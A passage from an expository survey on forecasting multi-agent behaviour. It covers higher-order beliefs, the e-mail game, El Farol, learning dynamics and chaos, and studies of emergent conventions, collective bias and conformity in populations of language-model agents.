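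In a version of their example with one payoff changed, Rowena chooses Up or Down, Colin chooses left or right, and Matt chooses west or east. Down always pays Rowena 0.8. Up pays her 1 if Colin chooses left and Matt west, or if Colin chooses right and Matt east, and nothing otherwise. She thinks each of them is equally likely to choose either option. If she also thinks they choose independently, Up is worth 0.5 to her, so she should choose Down. But if she thinks they always choose left and west together or right and east together, Up is worth 1 and she should choose it.

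An observer who knows that Rowena's beliefs about Colin and about Matt are each 50:50 still cannot tell what she will do. The observer has both beliefs right but is missing what she believes about the pair, for instance that the two men watch the same signal. In Aumann and Brandenburger's original version, all three players are rational and their beliefs about each single partner are common knowledge, yet those beliefs don't form an equilibrium.

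Beliefs about several partners matter in more ordinary games too. In the stag hunt that Camerer and colleagues discuss, a player who co-operates earns 1 if everyone else does too and nothing otherwise, while a player who refuses always earns 0.4. A one-step player thinks each partner co-operates with probability ½. With one partner, he expects to earn 0.5 by co-operating, so he co-operates. With two partners who choose separately, the chance that both co-operate is ¼, so he refuses. He would co-operate with two partners if he thought they always made the same choice. His belief about each partner is the same in all three cases. Real groups co-operate less in such games as they get larger.

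### The e-mail game

Even with two players, an observer who predicts the outcome from their beliefs about the situation may need to know very many levels of their beliefs about each other's beliefs. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives the standard example. Here is a version with numbers.

Rowena and Colin can each go to a café or to a festival ground. There is a festival on 30% of days, and only Rowena hears about it directly. If there is a festival, meeting there is worth 1 to each of them and going to the café is worth nothing. If there isn't, meeting at the café is worth 1 to each. Anyone who goes to the festival ground alone, or when there is no festival, loses 2. On festival days Rowena's computer automatically sends Colin's a message, his confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, and the exchange stops when one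 is. Each person can see how many messages their own computer has sent.

1. If there is no festival, Rowena goes to the café.
2. If Colin receives no message, there is a 99.6% chance that there is no festival, so he goes to the café.
3. Suppose Rowena's computer sends a message and receives no confirmation. The network lost either her message or Colin's reply. The message is slightly more likely, with a probability of 50.25%, because Colin only replies if it arrives. So Colin has probably heard nothing and is going to the café. Even if he would go to the festival after receiving a message, her expected payoff from going is $0.4975 \times 1 - 0.5025 \times 2 = -0.51$. She goes to the café.
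4. Suppose Colin receives a message and confirms it, but hears nothing more. By the same calculation, Rowena is probably in the position described in step 3 and on her way to the café, so he goes there too.
5. The argument repeats for any number of messages.

Rowena and Colin never go to the festival, although on an average festival day the computers send a hundred messages before one goes missing. If they had both heard a public announcement, each could reasonably have gone and expected the other to go. After twenty messages have arrived, each knows that the festival is on, knows that the other knows, and so on for roughly twenty levels. An observer who reads the first ten levels will find exactly the same beliefs that a public announcement would have produced.

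The result depends on how the information reaches the players. According to *Faulty Communication*, it still holds when the messages are timed more realistically and when there are more than two players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the chain of messages with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. If the mediator's messages fail rarely enough, the players can coordinate on the better but riskier option without anything close to common knowledge.

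In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the problem is general. For any agent and any action that is rationalizable for it, there is another possible agent whose beliefs are as close as one likes to the first agent's, up to any chosen order, and for whom that action is the *only* rationalizable one. The proof assumes that each action would be best in some conceivable situation, whatever the others did. In the meeting problem, then, two people may seem to share the belief that A and B are equally good, to whatever order an observer has checked, but their higher-order beliefs could still make either A or B the only reasonable choice.

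So an observer who reads the agents' beliefs only up to some order, and can't directly read what each agent expects the others to do, cannot safely rule out any rationalizable action. This is harmless when only one action is rationalizable, because a sufficiently deep and accurate reading will then find it. The theorem shows that troublesome belief hierarchies exist near every ordinary one, but it is no reason to think that real agents often have them.

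### Agents who stop after a few steps

The natural reply is that nobody reasons this far. In Camerer and colleagues' model with $\tau = 1.5$, fewer than 2% of players take five or more steps of reasoning. If an agent takes only two steps, its twentieth-order beliefs can't affect what it does, so an observer only needs to know its beliefs up to the depth at which it reasons.

Whether this gets Rowena and Colin to the festival depends on what a player who takes no steps of reasoning does. If that player goes whenever they have heard that the festival is on, a one-step player goes once they are sure that the other has heard. Each extra step requires at most one more message, so once ten messages have arrived, any pair who take two or three steps will go. If the zero-step player instead chooses at random, as Camerer and colleagues assume, a one-step player expects to lose half a point by going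 and stays away, as does everyone who takes more steps. The players then never go, as in Rubinstein's argument, but for a much simpler reason.

On this reply, the observer therefore needs to know only a finite number of levels of belief, provided that he also knows how many steps each agent reasons and what it assumes an unthinking partner will do. The number of steps varies a lot. In one set of guessing games, the fitted average, $\tau$, was roughly twice as high when the prize was $4 as when it was $1, though only 14 people played for the larger sum. Asking players what they expect others to do also sometimes raises the number of steps, so asking about beliefs may change the behaviour that the observer wants to forecast.

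*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* hypothesises that language models reason to a greater depth as they get larger, until large models reach the equilibrium by reasoning and no longer resemble people. If so, an observer would have to know higher-order beliefs for larger models than for smaller ones.

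## What happens when agents keep revising their models of one another?

Agents who meet repeatedly can learn about one another from each round. When one agent acts on its beliefs, the others see the action and revise their own beliefs, and their new behaviour then changes what the first agent believes. Even a perfectly accurate description of every agent's partner models will therefore be out of date after the next round.

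To forecast further ahead, an observer also has to know how each agent updates its beliefs from what it sees, including in future rounds.

### A bar that is pleasant when it isn't full

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if they expect fewer than 60. They can't consult each other and know only the attendance in past weeks.

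A forecast that everybody believes defeats itself. If they all expect 30 people, all 100 go, and if they all expect 80, nobody does.

Arthur simulated this by giving each person a private set of simple predictors. Suppose the last five weekly attendances were 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. One predictor repeats last week's number, 35. Another reflects that number around 50 and predicts 65, and a third repeats the number from five weeks ago, 76. Each person tracks how accurate their predictors have been and acts on the best one. Somebody who currently trusts the first predictor goes to the bar, while somebody who trusts the second stays at home.

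Average attendance settled at 60 in all of Arthur's experiments. On average, 60% of the predictors in use forecast fewer than 60 people and 40% forecast more, but people kept changing which predictors they used.

Average attendance holds steady because a lasting imbalance in the forecasts corrects itself. If 70% of the active predictors forecast a crowd for several weeks, only about 30 people would come. Predictors that had forecast about 30 would then have the best records, so people would switch to them and attendance would rise. Regular cycles disappear in a similar way, because people who notice that every third week is busy stay away in those weeks. Arthur found it hard to turn this into an exact proof. The result also requires some variety among the predictors. If none of them could forecast more than 60, everybody would go every week. If all 100 people had the same predictors, they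 would see the same track records and make the same choice, so attendance would always be 0 or 100.

In Arthur's bar, average attendance is easier to forecast than any one person's attendance. An observer can predict that attendance will average about 60 without examining anyone's predictors. To predict whether a particular person will go on a Thursday next March, the observer would need everyone's predictors and would have to simulate every week until then. But a manager deciding how many staff to hire for next Thursday needs that week's attendance, which is harder to predict than the average because the customers have already removed the most obvious patterns by acting on them.

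In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and those on the less popular side win. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) summarises later work as showing that players with diverse strategies keep the numbers close to the target, while players who reason alike make correlated choices that swing the numbers from one extreme to the other.

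### Ants with two sources of food

People at El Farol try to avoid the crowd. When agents follow each other instead, the average can be a poor guide to the group. Entomologists offered ants two identical sources of food and found that most of the ants used one of them, then after a while turned to the other. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, explained this with a model in which ants have no beliefs about each other at all. At each step, chance picks one of the $N$ ants. If $m$ ants are at the other source, it switches with probability

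$$\varepsilon + r\,\frac{m}{N-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that it switches by itself and $r$ is the chance that an ant from the other source recruits it when they meet.

The colony's behaviour depends on the ratio $\varepsilon(N-1)/r$. When it is above 1, a fairly even split is the most common state, and when it is below 1, the ants tend to crowd at one source. For example, with 100 ants, $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and $r = 0.99$, the ratio is 0.5. In the long run, at least 90 ants are at the same source 42% of the time, and each source has between 40 and 60 ants only 13% of the time. If each ant chose a source by an independent coin toss, the second figure would be 96%.

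A colony of 1,000 ants that follow the same rule has a ratio of about 5, so it mostly stays fairly evenly split. Even an experimenter who had measured the rule perfectly would need to know the colony's size to predict whether it will swing. Watching one ant for a long time would not be enough either, because ants in both colonies spend half their time at each source.

The swings need no outside cause, because a single random process produces the majorities and the changes between them. Kirman stresses that the colony is therefore not moving between two equilibria. He suggested that the same mechanism lies behind herding in financial markets. An observer can work out how often the colony will be lopsided, but not which source will be popular next month. Knowing what every ant currently prefers wouldn't help, since the outcome depends on chance meetings that have not happened yet.

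### Predicting an opponent who is predicting you

Neither the ants nor the people at the bar reason about any particular partner. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that in some games even perfectly rational agents can't settle on accurate models of each other.

In their example, Ann and Bea each turn a penny to heads or tails once a day. If the pennies match, Bea buys Ann an ice cream (for two heads) or a milk shake (for two tails). If they don't match, Ann buys Bea a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who played heads. Neither knows how much the other likes these prizes. For now, we assume that each cares only about today's prize.

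Suppose Ann and Bea each choose heads or tails every day, and Ann wants their choices to match while Bea wants them to differ. If Ann predicts that Bea will probably play tails, Ann will certainly play tails. But if Bea is also good at predicting, she foresees this and plays heads, so Ann's prediction is wrong. They can both predict well only if at least one of them intends to choose at random and the other knows the odds. A rational player chooses at random only when heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Each player's forecast of the other depends on her initial beliefs and what they have both done so far, so by any given day she could have arrived at only a finite number of forecasts. If the value she places on each prize could be any number within some range, the chance that one of those forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is zero. So every day at least one of them predicts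 badly.

Foster and Young prove a similar result for players who plan ahead. It covers two-player games that are nearly zero-sum (one player's gain is nearly the other's loss) and in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. The players don't know each other's exact payoffs and learn only from each other's actions. However they learn, it is practically certain that at least one player's forecasts never become reliably accurate and that play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium.

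The theorem depends heavily on perfect rationality, because a perfectly rational player always chooses heads if heads is better by even a millionth of a penny. A less rational player might choose heads only slightly more often than tails in that case. She could then play almost randomly without being exactly indifferent, and her opponent could learn the odds.

An earlier result seems to support the opposite conclusion. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule learn to predict each other, provided that their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Each player must give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using. In 1997 John Nachbar argued that this condition is very hard to satisfy. Suppose Ann and Bea each initially believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. As their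 estimates change, each of them plays heads for certain on some days and tails for certain on others, so each is using a strategy that the other ruled out at the start. Nachbar's argument concerns which initial beliefs are plausible, whereas Foster and Young's theorem holds for any initial beliefs.

These results limit what the players can predict, but an observer with more information can do better. Someone who knew Ann's forecast and tastes could predict exactly what she will do tomorrow, even when her forecast is wrong. Foster and Young point out that an outsider may see regular averages even when the players fail to predict each other. For instance, if both players use fictitious play, their long-run shares of heads approach the equilibrium.

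### Adjusting without knowing what the others want

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, show that the failure can occur without any assumption about rationality. They call a learning process uncoupled if the way each player changes strategy may depend on everybody's current strategies and on the player's own payoffs, but not on the payoffs of others. Most learning rules are uncoupled, since it is much easier to see what people do than why they do it. They prove that no smooth uncoupled process reaches equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

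In one of their examples, three players each choose between two options. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each option half the time. Suppose some uncoupled process always led to equilibrium in this game and in games with slightly different payoffs.

1. Let players 2 and 3 choose each option half the time, while player 1 chooses his first option 51% of the time.
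2. A slight change in player 3's payoffs would make this the equilibrium, because player 1's odds in equilibrium have to be the ones that leave player 3 indifferent.
3. With those changed payoffs, player 1 must stay at 51%, since the process has to stay at an equilibrium once it gets there.
4. Player 1's adjustment can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so he must also stay at 51% in the original game, where 50% is the equilibrium.
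5. The same is true of the other two players, so none of them corrects a small departure of his own from 50%.

The matrix of the players' reactions to small departures from equilibrium has zeros along its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. The players can return to equilibrium after any small disturbance, in the strong sense the theorem requires, only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, which is impossible when the eigenvalues add up to zero.

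The theorem covers smooth processes without chance, in which players remember only the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell relax these assumptions in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. They show that players who sometimes experiment at random and recall the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no player randomises, whenever one exists.

Partner models that cover goals as well as behaviour might also help. If every player knew everyone's payoffs, they could all work out the equilibrium and move towards it, but the process would no longer be uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell contrast this with Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions for a single round, under which players who know each other's strategies and their own payoffs, and respond rationally, are already in equilibrium. The same information does not guarantee that players who start out of equilibrium will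 reach it.

### When small errors grow

Learning that never settles may still be easy to forecast if it repeats a regular cycle. It may also be chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, studied two rock–paper–scissors players who gradually made more use of the moves that had scored well. In the zero-sum version of the game, the players' path was simple from some starting points and chaotic from others.

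A simpler example shows why chaos makes forecasting hard. Suppose people like a café to be half full and avoid it if it was nearly empty or packed the day before. If a share $x$ of the town goes today, a share $4x(1-x)$ goes tomorrow. An observer knows this rule exactly but measures today's share as 40.1% when it is 40.0%.

| Day | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share (%) | 40.0 | 15.4 | 99.8 | 2.5 | 35.8 | 29.8 |
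| Forecast (%) | 40.1 | 15.1 | 99.9 | 0.9 | 13.7 | 99.7 |

After ten days the forecast is useless. Small errors double every day on average, so reading the starting share ten times more accurately would add only three or four days. More generally, if errors grow on average like $e^{\lambda t}$, an initial error $\delta$ stays below a tolerable error $\Delta$ for about

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

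Forecasting twice as far ahead therefore requires far more than twice the accuracy. For a group that learns chaotically, even a very good probe would soon stop being useful, and today's probes often give incorrect readings of much simpler facts about an opponent.

Long-run frequencies are still predictable. From almost any starting share, the café is at least 90% full or at most 10% full on about 41% of days. That is close to the 42% for Kirman's colony of 100 ants, even though the ants move at random and the café involves no chance. An observer who counted only how often each state occurs would have trouble telling the two systems apart.

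Chaotic learning also occurs in games other than rock–paper–scissors. When theorists generated complicated two-player games at random and let the players learn by reinforcement, play settled at a single resting point, settled at one of a huge number of possible resting points, or became chaotic, depending on the game and how the players learned. *Coupled Replicator Equations* reports both regular cycles and chaos among players who gradually forget the past. All this work concerns mathematical learners, so it doesn't show how often people or computer agents behave this way.

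### Games in which learning settles

Hart and Mas-Colell list several kinds of game in which uncoupled learning can be guaranteed to reach equilibrium, including two-player zero-sum and two-player potential games. In these games, a player's own payoffs carry information about the other player's. In a zero-sum game, for instance, one player's gain is the other's loss.

In a potential game, each outcome has a single number for the whole group, called the potential. When one player alone changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. The game can have any number of players. If they switch one at a time, and only when they gain by it, every switch raises the potential, so with a finite number of possible outcomes they must eventually stop.

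Arthur's bar problem is a potential game if each person gets 1 for a pleasant evening there, −1 for a crowded one and 0 for staying at home. With $n$ people in the bar, the potential is $n$ up to $n = 59$ and falls by 1 for each further person. So if people reconsider one at a time and can see how full the bar is, attendance reaches 59 and stays there. Arthur's people never settle because they all decide at once, using figures from past weeks. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and only the interaction structure differs.

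Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that under fictitious play in two-player zero-sum games, the overall frequencies of the players' moves always approach an equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the chaos in rock–paper–scissors, which arises under a different learning rule. That chaos also concerns the players' path from round to round, which can keep changing while their frequencies over a long history settle down.

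Even when agents' beliefs about one another converge, their behaviour may not match those beliefs. Suppose two people who want to meet at A or B use fictitious play, meaning that each goes where the other has gone more often so far. Each starts with a slight hunch about where the other will go, counted as a fraction of a visit.

| Round | Agent 1's tally of agent 2 | Agent 1 goes to | Agent 2's tally of agent 1 | Agent 2 goes to |
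|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 1, B 1.5 | B | A 1.5, B 1 | A |
| 2 | A 2, B 1.5 | A | A 1.5, B 2 | B |
| 3 | A 2, B 2.5 | B | A 2.5, B 2 | A |
| 4 | A 3, B 2.5 | A | A 2.5, B 3 | B |

The pattern continues forever, so the two people never meet. Both tallies approach 50:50, which is an equilibrium of the game, and two people who chose independently with those odds would meet half the time. By round 1,000, an observer who reads their beliefs to the nearest percentage point will see 50:50 on both sides and may well predict an even chance of meeting. The half-visit that decides where each of them goes is too small to show after rounding.

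### Telling the agents the forecast

An observer who publishes a forecast adds to the information that agents learn from. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. Let $g(x)$ be the outcome when the forecaster announces $x$. The forecast is correct if $g(x) = x$. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one correct forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the announcement.

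The condition fails at El Farol. If everybody believes the announcement, attendance is 100 for any forecast below 60 and 0 for any forecast of 60 or more, so no forecast is correct. Suppose instead that people differ in how much crowding they can stand, with their limits spread evenly between 40 and 80. Attendance is then $g(x) = 200 - 2.5x$ for a forecast $x$ between 40 and 80, and a forecast of about 57 is correct.

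The forecaster may not find this number by trial and error. If the forecaster first announces 57 and then always announces the previous week's attendance, weekly attendance is roughly 58, 56, 59, 52, 71, 22, 100 and 0, and then alternates between 100 and 0. A forecaster who knew how people respond to announcements could calculate the number.

The bank with a hundred depositors has the opposite problem, because more than one forecast can be correct. If all the depositors believe that the bank will survive, nobody withdraws and it does, but if they all believe that it will fail, they all withdraw and it fails. A forecaster they trusted would be right either way, and would in effect be choosing the outcome.

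A list of 59 names can be a correct forecast for Arthur's original bar, although no single number can, because the list identifies who will go as well as how many. People on the list expect a pleasant evening and go. Anyone else would be the sixtieth person and make the bar too crowded, so they stay at home.

### Language models at the bar

A group of copies of one language model may lack the variety that keeps average attendance at 60 in Arthur's model. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, play a version of El Farol for 20 rounds. An agent that went to the bar earned 10 points if at most six agents went and lost 2 if more did. Staying home earned 1 point. The agents always learned the previous round's attendance, and in some runs they also saw what some or all of the others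 had chosen.

Information about individual partners made the group worse off. The group's average total score, with later rounds counting slightly less, was 192 when agents saw nobody else's choices and 125 when they saw everyone's. Agents tended to avoid the choice they had just seen others make. That is sensible for one agent, but if all ten do it at once, they empty a crowded bar or fill an empty one. With these payoffs, ten agents who stayed at home every time would have scored 128, and ten who tossed fair coins would have averaged about 510.

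Ilami and Heydari chose the bar's capacity and the wording of the prompt to make attendance swing, so the experiment can't show how common such swings are among language models. The comparison between more and less information is still fair, because the payoffs and the rest of the prompt were the same in both conditions. But it used only one small model, and others may react differently.

Mori and Johnson tested older commercial models in groups of three or four. When four agents shared a bar with room for two, groups of smaller models overcrowded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Four agents deciding by coin toss would overcrowd it in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson suggest that more capable models reason alike and so make the same choices. But they acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in other ways, such as the personalities their prompts gave them.

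Their explanation is also doubtful because overcrowding doesn't require agents to move together. Four agents who decided independently, each going 74% of the time, would overcrowd the bar as often as the larger models did. In groups of three agents with an "optimistic" personality, the bar was overcrowded in 89% of rounds even though, by Mori and Johnson's own measure, the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. These agents may each have been too inclined to go. The rate of overcrowding is compatible with both this and synchronised reasoning, so an observer has to compare the agents' choices round by round to tell the two apart.

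Agents that can talk to each other seem to do better. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* describes the results of *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), in which 20 agents could communicate and form groups. Attendance fluctuated slightly above the limit. Arthur's simulated people came as close on average using only a few crude predictors each.

It is still unclear whether partner models contributed much to this behaviour, because Ilami and Heydari, like Mori and Johnson, analysed the agents' choices but not their expectations. To find out, an experimenter would have to read or ask for those expectations before each round and check whether they predict the next choice better than last week's attendance does.

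## Do tests of single language-model agents predict what populations of them do?

Companies usually test a language model one copy at a time because this is much cheaper than running a whole population of agents. Recent experiments suggest that tests of a single agent can predict a group's behaviour very well if they cover the situations the agent will meet in the group. A test that covers only the agent's first move can get even the direction of the outcome wrong.

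### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group settles on a convention, such as a word for a new object, when nobody is in charge. It resembles Lewis's meeting problem with many people who meet in pairs. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play it as follows:

1. A program picks two agents at random from a population, usually of 24.
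2. Each agent's prompt lists the permitted words in random order. It also describes the agent's last five interactions: what the agent said, what its partner said and how many points it won or lost.
3. Both agents choose a word at the same time.
4. If the words match, each agent gains 100 points. If not, each loses 50.
5. Both agents add the result to their memories, dropping the oldest entry if the memory is full, and the program picks another pair.

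The prompt describes a game between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and never mentions a population. An agent earns points for matching its current partner, and nothing extra if the whole group agrees. Even so, populations of all four models tested settled on a single word. With ten words to choose from, populations of three of the models shared a convention by round 15. A round is as many interactions as there are agents. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

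### Unbiased agents and biased groups

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether individual agents preferred some words by asking them for a first choice while their memories were still empty. They ran this test at least 5,000 times per model with the letters Q and M and found no significant preference in any model. Yet populations of every model settled on M more often than on Q.

The researchers traced the bias in one model, Llama 3.1 70B. With an empty memory, it chose M 50.8% of the time. On its second turn, it nearly always repeated its letter if that had matched its partner's and otherwise switched to its partner's letter, a pattern that favours neither letter. The bias appeared on the third turn. An agent that had said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M, chose M 84.8% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Averaged over the eight most common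 memories at that stage, the chance of M was 56.3%.

Suppose two of these agents meet three times in a row, and one starts with Q and the other with M. Like the two copiers who move at the same time, they will almost certainly swap letters and fail to match again. On the third turn, one says M with probability 0.549 and the other with probability 0.848. They agree on M with probability $0.549 \times 0.848 = 0.47$ and on Q with probability $0.451 \times 0.152 = 0.07$. Neither agent had a preference at the start, but they are nearly seven times as likely to agree on M as on Q.

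Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that one can't easily deduce the collective bias from isolated agents. This is true of the usual test for bias, which gives the agent an empty memory. But they found the source of the bias by giving one agent different memories and recording its choices, which is also a test of an isolated agent. The individual response rule already favoured M in situations that the usual test leaves out.

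### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be repeating their training text, which probably includes published research on such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what it resembled, what the best move was after a match and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a word that had matched. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. A population may therefore agree on a word because its members' training text already described that outcome. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code makes agents discard other words after a match, which makes agreement almost automatic.

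In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked models whether they were facing one player or a population, and every model always answered one player. If agents followed their own advice and stuck to the first word that matched, different pairs would stick to different words and the population would never agree. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents also sometimes abandoned a convention that everybody shared for another, which no agent following that advice would do.

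Both sides rely partly on the models' answers about the game, which may not reflect what produces their choices. But the reply is convincing about the bias, because an agent that knows such games end in agreement still has no reason to say M instead of Q. The objection is stronger against treating these populations as evidence about human societies. For forecasting the agents, it doesn't matter whether their response rule comes from published research, as long as they follow it in the group.

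### Recording a whole response rule

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured that rule completely for games with two words. Each interaction has four possible results, because the agent and its partner can each say either word. An agent that remembers up to five interactions can therefore have

$$1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1024 = 1365$$

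different memories. The researchers put each memory in a prompt and recorded the probability that the model gave to each word. They could then simulate a population of any size without running the model again. The program picks two agents, looks up their probabilities, draws a word for each and updates their memories. Runs with live models agreed closely with these simulations. (An agent's memory in this version simply holds its latest interactions, and populations still usually reach agreement, so the complaint about discarded words does not apply.)

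They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, with eleven pairs of words chosen because models tend to be biased about them. For each model and pair, they simulated 1,000 populations of 24 agents and compared the results with the choice of an agent with an empty memory. The two differed in three ways:

- **Amplified bias.** GPT-4o and Llama agents slightly preferred "Mexican" to "American", and their populations settled on "Mexican" more often than that preference would suggest.
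- **New bias.** Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their populations favoured "African".
- **Reversed bias.** Agents of both models preferred "straight" to "gay", but their populations favoured "gay".

The direction also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his". Flint and colleagues also tried to forecast the outcomes with a standard theory of the naming game, which gives each agent a fixed bias. The forecasts were closest for Phi, but even those were far off for five of the eleven pairs. An observer who knew exactly who meets whom could still forecast badly by assuming that an agent's first choice reveals its bias in every situation.

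### Why larger groups are more predictable

Group size also mattered. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 0.626 to 0.720, 0.981 and 1.00 as the population grew. Llama populations always reached the same result for one pair of words, even with only two agents. For another pair, Qwen populations remained partly unpredictable up to about 10,000 agents. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test of four agents would have predicted the wrong word for a group of 24.

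A simpler game shows how this can happen. Every agent starts by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B. In each later round, it hears two words picked at random from those the group has just said. If they are the same, it repeats that word. If they differ, it says A with probability 0.6. When a share $s$ of the group says A, the share expected to say A in the next round is

$$s^2 + 0.6 \times 2s(1-s) = 1.2s - 0.2s^2.$$

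Starting from 50%, this gives 55%, 60% and 65% over the first three rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. In a very large group, chance differences between choices average out, so A practically always wins. In a small group, everyone may happen to say B before the bias has much effect, and after that nobody hears A again. A wins in about 64% of groups of four, 85% of groups of ten and 99% of groups of 24. A test of the agents' first choice would show no bias in any of these groups.

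If agents said A and B equally often after hearing one of each, chance alone would determine which one the group settled on. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies a similar neutral case, in which 24 GPT-4o agents settle on one of three labels that none of them favoured.

The formula for the next share of A is an example of mean-field theory, which describes a large population by letting each agent respond to averages over the others, not to particular individuals. Flint and colleagues used the same idea with all 1,365 memories. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents with memory $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after meeting an agent with memory $j$. Then

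$$\text{rate of change of } x_k = \sum_{i,j} P_k(i,j)\,x_i x_j \;-\; x_k.$$

The sum counts agents who have memory $k$ after an interaction, and the last term subtracts those who had it before. The product $x_i x_j$ assumes that an agent's memory is unrelated to the memory of whoever it meets. This assumption is reasonable in a large population, but in a small one agents have often met before and remember the same events.

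The next step is to find the shares that stay constant, where the right-hand side is zero. Agreement on either word is one such state. The researchers then checked whether a population would return to agreement after a small disturbance. For most models and word pairs, either only agreement on the favoured word would recover, or agreement on either word would. In the latter case, the population's starting state determines which word wins. For Llama choosing between "less" and "more", neither agreement was stable, and large simulated populations did fail to agree.

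An agent's whole response rule therefore predicts the group very well, even though its first choice was a poor guide. For the largest groups, however, the theory has been checked only against simulations, since nobody ran 10,000 copies of the live models. Recording the whole rule is also practical only in very simple settings. With ten words instead of two, each interaction has 100 possible results, and an agent that remembers five interactions can have more than ten billion different memories.

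These populations also contained only one kind of model, and any agent could meet any other. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games with several models, the stronger model's preferred word takes over because larger models follow the majority of their memories more firmly. It is still an open question whether this firmness can be measured outside the population. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the recorded rules on networks, where agents may also have unequal numbers of contacts.

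### Agents who see the whole group

An agent in the naming game sees one partner at a time. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, instead showed each agent a list of everybody else's current opinion and asked which of two opinions it wanted to support. The opinions had meaningless names, and the agents had no memory. Let $m$ be the share of the group that holds the first opinion minus the share that holds the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

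$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

The number $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and at very high values it always joins the majority.

According to mean-field theory, a large group leans clearly to one side only if $\beta$ is above 1. Complete agreement requires a larger $\beta$, because an agent that sees everybody else agree still dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents therefore has about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters at any moment, which is less than one only if $\beta > \tfrac12 \ln N$. That threshold is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, $\beta$ also fell as the group grew. Agreement became practically unreachable above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

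Large groups in the naming game usually do agree, because each agent remembers at most five interactions however large the population is, and its response rule therefore stays the same. By contrast, De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents a list as long as the group, and the agents followed the majority less closely when the list was longer. An observer who measured $\beta$ in a group of 50 therefore could not safely use it for a group of 500.

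When the opinions mean something, agents may also prefer one of them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions and added a bias $h$ to the formula:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}.$$

A group can stay on the side its members would not choose alone if their bias is weak enough compared with the pull of the majority. For $\beta = 2$, the limit in theory is a bias of about 0.27. With a bias of 0.2, an agent facing an evenly divided group picks its favourite 69% of the time, but a large group that starts with nearly everyone on the other side will stay there, with about 94% supporting the opinion they like less. With a bias of 0.3, the agent picks its favourite 77% of the time, and the group will always return to it.

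Groups of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B behaved in both ways, depending on the opinions they chose between. When they started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first, but when 90% started with the second, virtually all runs ended with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels ended with renewable energy whatever the starting split. The researchers then tested the theory on 20 random pairs of opinions per model, with 95% of agents starting on the less favoured side. The theory correctly distinguished the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one.

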